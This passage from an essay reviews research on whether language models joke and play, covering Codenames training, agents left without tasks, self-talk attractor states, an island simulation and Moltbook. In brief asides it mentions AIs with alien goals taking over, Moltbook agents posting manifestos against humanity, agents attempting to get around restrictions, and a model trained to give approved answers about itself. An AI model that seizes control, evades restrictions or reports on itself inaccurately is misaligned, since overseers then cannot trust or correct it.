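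Agents that work together might have more use for a test of shared knowledge. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained models on a version of the word game Codenames, which comes close to one. A model sees two groups of words and gives a one-word clue to the first group. "Platform", for example, could link a chair, an altar and a stage. A second model then sees all the words mixed together and guesses which ones the clue refers to. The reward is

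share of target words guessed − share of other words guessed − share of guesses not on the board

If there are four words in each group and the second model picks three targets and one other word, the reward is 3/4 − 1/4, or 0.5.

A clue, like a joke, works only if the other side makes the same connection. But in Flamson and Barrett's account, a joke also has to baffle outsiders, and this reward doesn't favor clues that outsiders would miss. Two agents could play a few rounds to check whether they associate ideas in similar ways before they share a task, though comparing version numbers or answering a standard list of questions would usually be quicker.

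### Making a joke, judging it and enjoying it

None of these substitutes requires amusement, and the tests of AI humor don't measure it. Making people laugh, detecting what they will find funny and finding something funny oneself are different abilities. People usually have all three to some degree, but can use one without another. A comedian may be tired of a joke that still makes audiences laugh, and an editor can pick a winning caption that she doesn't find funny.

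The joke ratings test the first ability and the caption rankings test the second. The third is much harder to observe. *Does AI understand chess humour?* (ChessBase, 2026) showed chess cartoons to AI systems to find out whether they thought the cartoons were funny or only knew what people find funny, but could not settle the question. A model that types "ha ha" offers little evidence because, unlike an ape that laughs when tickled, it learned when to do so from people's writing.

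Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that humor would survive if AIs with very different goals took over, and they think its loss would be tragic. They write that whatever humor did for our ancestors seems to have been "incredibly specific and rife with contingencies". If so, minds with a different history would be unlikely to develop it. The evidence from apes partly supports them, because it ties our laughter to the way one family of animals plays. If Hurley, Dennett and Adams are right, humor serves a less accidental need, since many kinds of mind have to catch their own mistakes. But few of those minds would need to enjoy catching mistakes or invent cartoons to help them do it.

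One reply is that language models learn at least the skill from the human writing they train on, as their scores on the caption tests show. Soares and Yudkowsky make their claim about AIs that begin without "some seed of care" for such things, and training on human text might conceivably plant one. But a model can predict what people will laugh at without finding it funny, and a company that sells a witty assistant needs it only to produce the jokes.

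## Language models without a task: does anything they do count as play?

A caption test shows what a model can do when someone asks it for a joke. Play has to start without a request, so several researchers have given language models plenty of time and no task.

### Eighteen agents left alone

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models three times each. Every agent could save notes and send messages to a human operator, and the program restarted it after each response, for ten cycles in all. Szeider told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. But the prompt also described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore, so doing nothing would have gone against part of the prompt.

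Seven agents set themselves projects. One, running OpenAI's o3, designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave a repellent trail as well as an attractive one. It wrote a program it had no way to run, then found four bugs by working through the code in text. Four other agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent, for instance, predicted what it would do first in its next cycle and got it wrong. The remaining seven wrote philosophy about their own nature.

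The model largely determined the result. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned into philosophy. Only Grok 4 produced one run of each kind. The operator wrote only in reply, but the replies still influenced the runs. After the operator mentioned being mortal, one Opus agent ended its run with thoughts on how finite lives gain meaning.

### Two copies of one model

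For the system card of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on its tests of the model, Anthropic let two copies talk to each other for 30 turns and repeated this 200 times. In at least 90 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and most of the conversations ended with spiritual poetry, emoji or silence. The word "consciousness" came up about 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

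When the copies could end the conversation, they ended it after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual part. Much of the strangest material therefore came from a setup that kept the conversation going past its natural end. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the effect to an image generator that repeatedly copies its own output until a slight bias becomes a caricature. If each reply were 10 percent more effusive than the last, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after seven replies and 17 times as effusive after 30.

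In the experiments reported in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, pairs of GPT-5.2 instead kept designing frameworks and procedures. One pair that had to talk about climbing ended up repeating the same sentence about gym grades to each other. Another pair was told not to produce frameworks, protocols or decision trees, but had produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22.

The most common topic also changes from one model version to the next. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an outside summary of later Anthropic tests, reports that it was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72 percent of conversations, and performativity for Claude Opus 4.6, at about 46 percent. *Section 7* of the summary reports that Claude Mythos Preview most often discussed uncertainty and that 55 percent of its conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself.

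### An office and an island

AI agents left free to choose what to do often produce very little. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in simulated public-service workspaces, such as a folder of records for planning hospital wards. Three of their prompts left the agent free, including one that consisted only of "Do what you want." In these runs, 97 percent of agents read the records, but fewer than 19 percent produced a file or set themselves a task. In an almost empty workspace, 16 percent did. Across the whole experiment, agents used more than a quarter of their turns to reread files.

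The share of free runs that produced something ranged from zero for Gemma 3 to 90 percent for Apertus, a Swiss model, though more than half of Apertus's runs produced only boilerplate. About a third of the agents wrote that they needed an instruction, but the program gave them no way to ask for one. *OpenLife* (2026) likewise found that long-running agents in a chat community mostly reacted to others and seldom started anything themselves.

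In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put 13 separate Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with a virtual body, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. They climbed hills, built towers and arranged the cubes into mandalas and constellations. One agent bowled with the rock, and when it lost the ring in the ocean, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. Another made a different picture on the ground almost every hour, including a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat.

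The agents had a file describing their character, which included the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." To check whether the file explained their behavior, the team ran five more agents with a shorter prompt and no character file. Their range of activities was not clearly different from that of the first group. The choice of model mattered more. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6 had the full character file but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and these agents spent more of their time resting or tidying their files.

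The island agents also learned. When Cloos and colleagues later asked them to put as many objects as possible on the highest peak within an hour, they averaged 10.3, compared with 3.5 for agents new to the island. Six agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the island's designers didn't know. But one agent wrote down that jumping was useless for climbing and never got onto a platform in 30 hours. The comparison also doesn't show whether the agents improved because they played or just because they had 30 hours of experience, since no group spent that time on drills.

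### Who was posting on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and seemed to be the same experiment on a huge scale. Within days, its agents had founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked for human influence in the timing of posts. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, usually of four hours or more, whereas people can prompt an agent at any moment. Li's measure is

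standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with enough posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this standard and 54.8 percent were influenced. None of six viral episodes, including the religion, started with a clearly autonomous agent. Timing is an imperfect guide because an unreliable server can also make an agent post irregularly.

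Even an agent that posts regularly follows a file that somebody wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. One file reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) grants "FULL autonomy" but also includes the instruction that it is "better to engage than stay silent." If an agent with this file started a conversation for no apparent reason, it would still be following its instructions.

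*Form Without Function* (2026) separates the influence of the platform's instructions from that of the models by comparing the agents' behavior before and after the instructions changed. The amount of posting and spam changed overnight, but the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same. The instructions therefore explain much of how active the agents were, while the models explain their tone and vocabulary.

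### Choosing which potion to brew

None of these studies had a human comparison group, but Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compared 175 people with five models, running each model 50 times. The participants played an alchemy game with six potions. In each of 144 rounds, they chose a potion and guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients. They earned nothing extra for learning the recipes and didn't know that a test would follow.

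People gradually learned a range of recipes and then kept cycling through the potions they had mastered. They spread their choices about as widely as someone choosing evenly among five of the six potions. They brewed the right potion in 40 percent of rounds and scored 64 percent on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they tended to find one easy recipe and repeat it. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human pattern and had nearly perfect test scores, but its runs varied much less than people did. Asking models to reason first, or to act like a student in the experiment, made little difference overall.

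GPT-5 and Qwen3 treated the message that a potion had worked as something to collect, although nothing depended on it. The human players' cycles look more like play. But practicing a recipe also helps a person remember it, and a model that can read the whole history of the game doesn't need to practice for that reason.

### Burghardt's criteria, one by one

The island is the best candidate for play, so it is the fairest place to apply Burghardt's five criteria.

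1. **Not fully functional.** The pictures made of cubes disappeared within the hour and achieved nothing. But hardly anything on the island has a function, so this criterion is too easy to meet there. Throwing experiments that improved an agent's notes are closer to work.
2. **Spontaneous or rewarding.** Nobody suggested bowling. The program did tell agents to continue whenever they stopped, but some answered with a single dot and rested, so they could decline to act. Whether anything was pleasurable is unknown, and the criterion doesn't require it.
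3. **Different from the serious version.** Bowling with a rock and standing in a circle of cubes as the hour hand of a clock both qualify. It is harder to say what the serious version of a mandala would be.
4. **Repeated but not rigid.** The agent that made a new picture almost every hour meets this clearly. The pair of GPT-5.2 models stuck on one sentence about climbing fails it, as a pacing bear does, and so do agents that keep rereading the same file.
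5. **Relaxed.** The agents had no competing task and no shortage of computing time, so they meet this by default. A real test would give an agent a deadline or a shrinking budget and check whether it drops the mandalas first, as hungry monkeys drop their games.

The island agents clearly meet the third and fourth criteria, but they meet the others only if those criteria are read loosely. Cloos and colleagues also removed the models' names from the runs and had a newer Claude model score how playful they were. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the much smaller Haiku 4.5. These scores are weaker evidence than the behavior itself, because a Claude model may be biased toward the kind of behavior other Claude models produce.

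### Needless obstacles

Some definitions of play require more than Burghardt's. In *Homo Ludens* (1938), the historian Johan Huizinga described play as a free activity, set apart from ordinary life, that follows its own fixed rules and brings no material gain. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand but accepts a rule against it because the rule makes golf possible.

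Engineers call some learning agents "autotelic" because they set their own goals. A typical one picks a goal, such as pushing a cube to a certain spot, and rewards itself for reaching it. Like the curious agents rewarded for learning progress, it favors goals it is still getting better at reaching.

Such an agent doesn't meet Suits's definition because, although its goal is unnecessary, it takes the easiest route there, like a golfer who walks to the hole and drops the ball in. It fits Huizinga's account only partly, because it has no rules of its own. Its designers usually want it to learn skills for later work, but that alone doesn't rule out play, since kittens' play may also have evolved because it builds skills they need later.

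The island agents come closer to play. One surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop around it without touching the ground, though walking would have been easier. Another claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, then checked its timing and found that the cube had never really left its grasp. It canceled the record and started again under stricter rules. Nobody else would have noticed the error, so its correction is good evidence that the agent treated its own rules as binding.

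Suits also requires the player to accept the rules for the sake of the activity, and it is much harder to check why an agent hops than whether it does. Huizinga wrote, "Animals play, so they must be more than merely mechanical things." If the island agents do play, this argument fails, because a mechanical thing can play too.

### Imitation or disposition?

The best argument that the agents are imitating people is that their activities are so human. Bowling, mandalas and memorials are common in the text the models learned from. The island agents received only lists of coordinates, not images, yet they arranged cubes into butterflies, which matter mainly to someone who can see them. A model told that it is "a being living in your world" may be continuing the story of a castaway. Szeider thinks training on human text is also the most plausible explanation for his agents' behavior.

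Reports of enthusiasm are weak evidence against this. Szeider asked all six models to rate how much experience each agent seemed to have, from 1 to 10, and the same record could score 1 or 9 depending on which model rated it. GPT-5 gave its own records a 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own an average of 8.3. *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, an analysis of Anthropic's welfare tests, concludes that the model used on the island had learned to give approved answers about itself.

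But imitation alone doesn't explain why models that learned from much of the same text behave so differently. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), seven models debated copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics, and each settled into its own pattern whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, Claude Haiku drew its partners into commenting on the conversation. Opus 4.7 kept its variety on the island without the character file, and GPT-5.2 kept designing procedures even when its instructions forbade it. These habits belong to the models at least in the sense that they appear in many settings and persist when the prompt changes.

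Models' preferences also predict some of what they do. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, asked five older models how motivated they were to do various tasks. They rated coding high and counting to a billion low. In separate sessions, the models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. But a promise of $1,000, which they could not spend, also raised their ratings, as it would raise a person's motivation in a story.

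The two explanations are compatible. Human text probably supplied the games, and later training made some models more likely to start one. A game learned from others can still be play, as hopscotch is for children who learn it from other children.

### Charm as fitness

Developers put some of these traits in on purpose. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic lists curiosity among the traits it wants and hopes that Claude can have fun and play where appropriate. OpenAI's reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which produced the goblins, was also meant to make a model entertaining. The people who run agents add traits too. The character file on the island, modeled on those of a popular agent program, includes the line "Humor is allowed" and an instruction to use natural wit rather than forced jokes.

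Such traits can raise a model's fitness because people choose assistants, pay for them and rate their answers. If raters prefer the more charming of two equally correct answers 55 percent of the time, training on those ratings will favor charm. The agents on Moltbook also respond to approval. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 of them for a month, found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes and drifted away from their assigned personalities.

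A program that buys answers from another program gets nothing from a joke and still pays for the tokens. Suppose charm adds c to the cost of a reply, people value it at b, and a share h of customers are people. Charm in every reply pays if

h · b > c

If b is 0.5 cents and c is 0.1 cents, at least a fifth of the customers have to be people. But a developer can use a line in the prompt to turn the jokes on for people and off for programs, so the trait could survive in the model even if most of its customers had no use for it. It would be at greater risk if the developer trained a separate, cheaper model for programs.

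The evidence that training for agentic work removes playfulness is indirect and mixed. GPT-5 and o3 spent their free time on projects, and GPT-5.5 did little on the island, as one might expect from models trained heavily on tasks. Yet Opus 4.7 played more than any other model there while running inside a tool for programmers. The clearest sign of a loss comes from OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions from different stages of training. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, pairs of early versions from its reinforcement learning stage discussed physics and vampire squid. By step 2,300, four out of five conversations had shrunk to meditative one-liners. But there were only five conversations per version, and none tested play. A better experiment would compare one model's behavior on the island before and after agentic training.

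Buyers may remove the trait without meaning to. Kozachek and Srivastava report that their university used their test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. The university counted false statements and attempts to get around restrictions as failures, and boilerplate as a drawback. It chose Mistral Small, which made none of these errors in its files and almost never tested its limits. Mistral Small was also among the models that did least when free, and without a task it tended to write that it needed an instruction.
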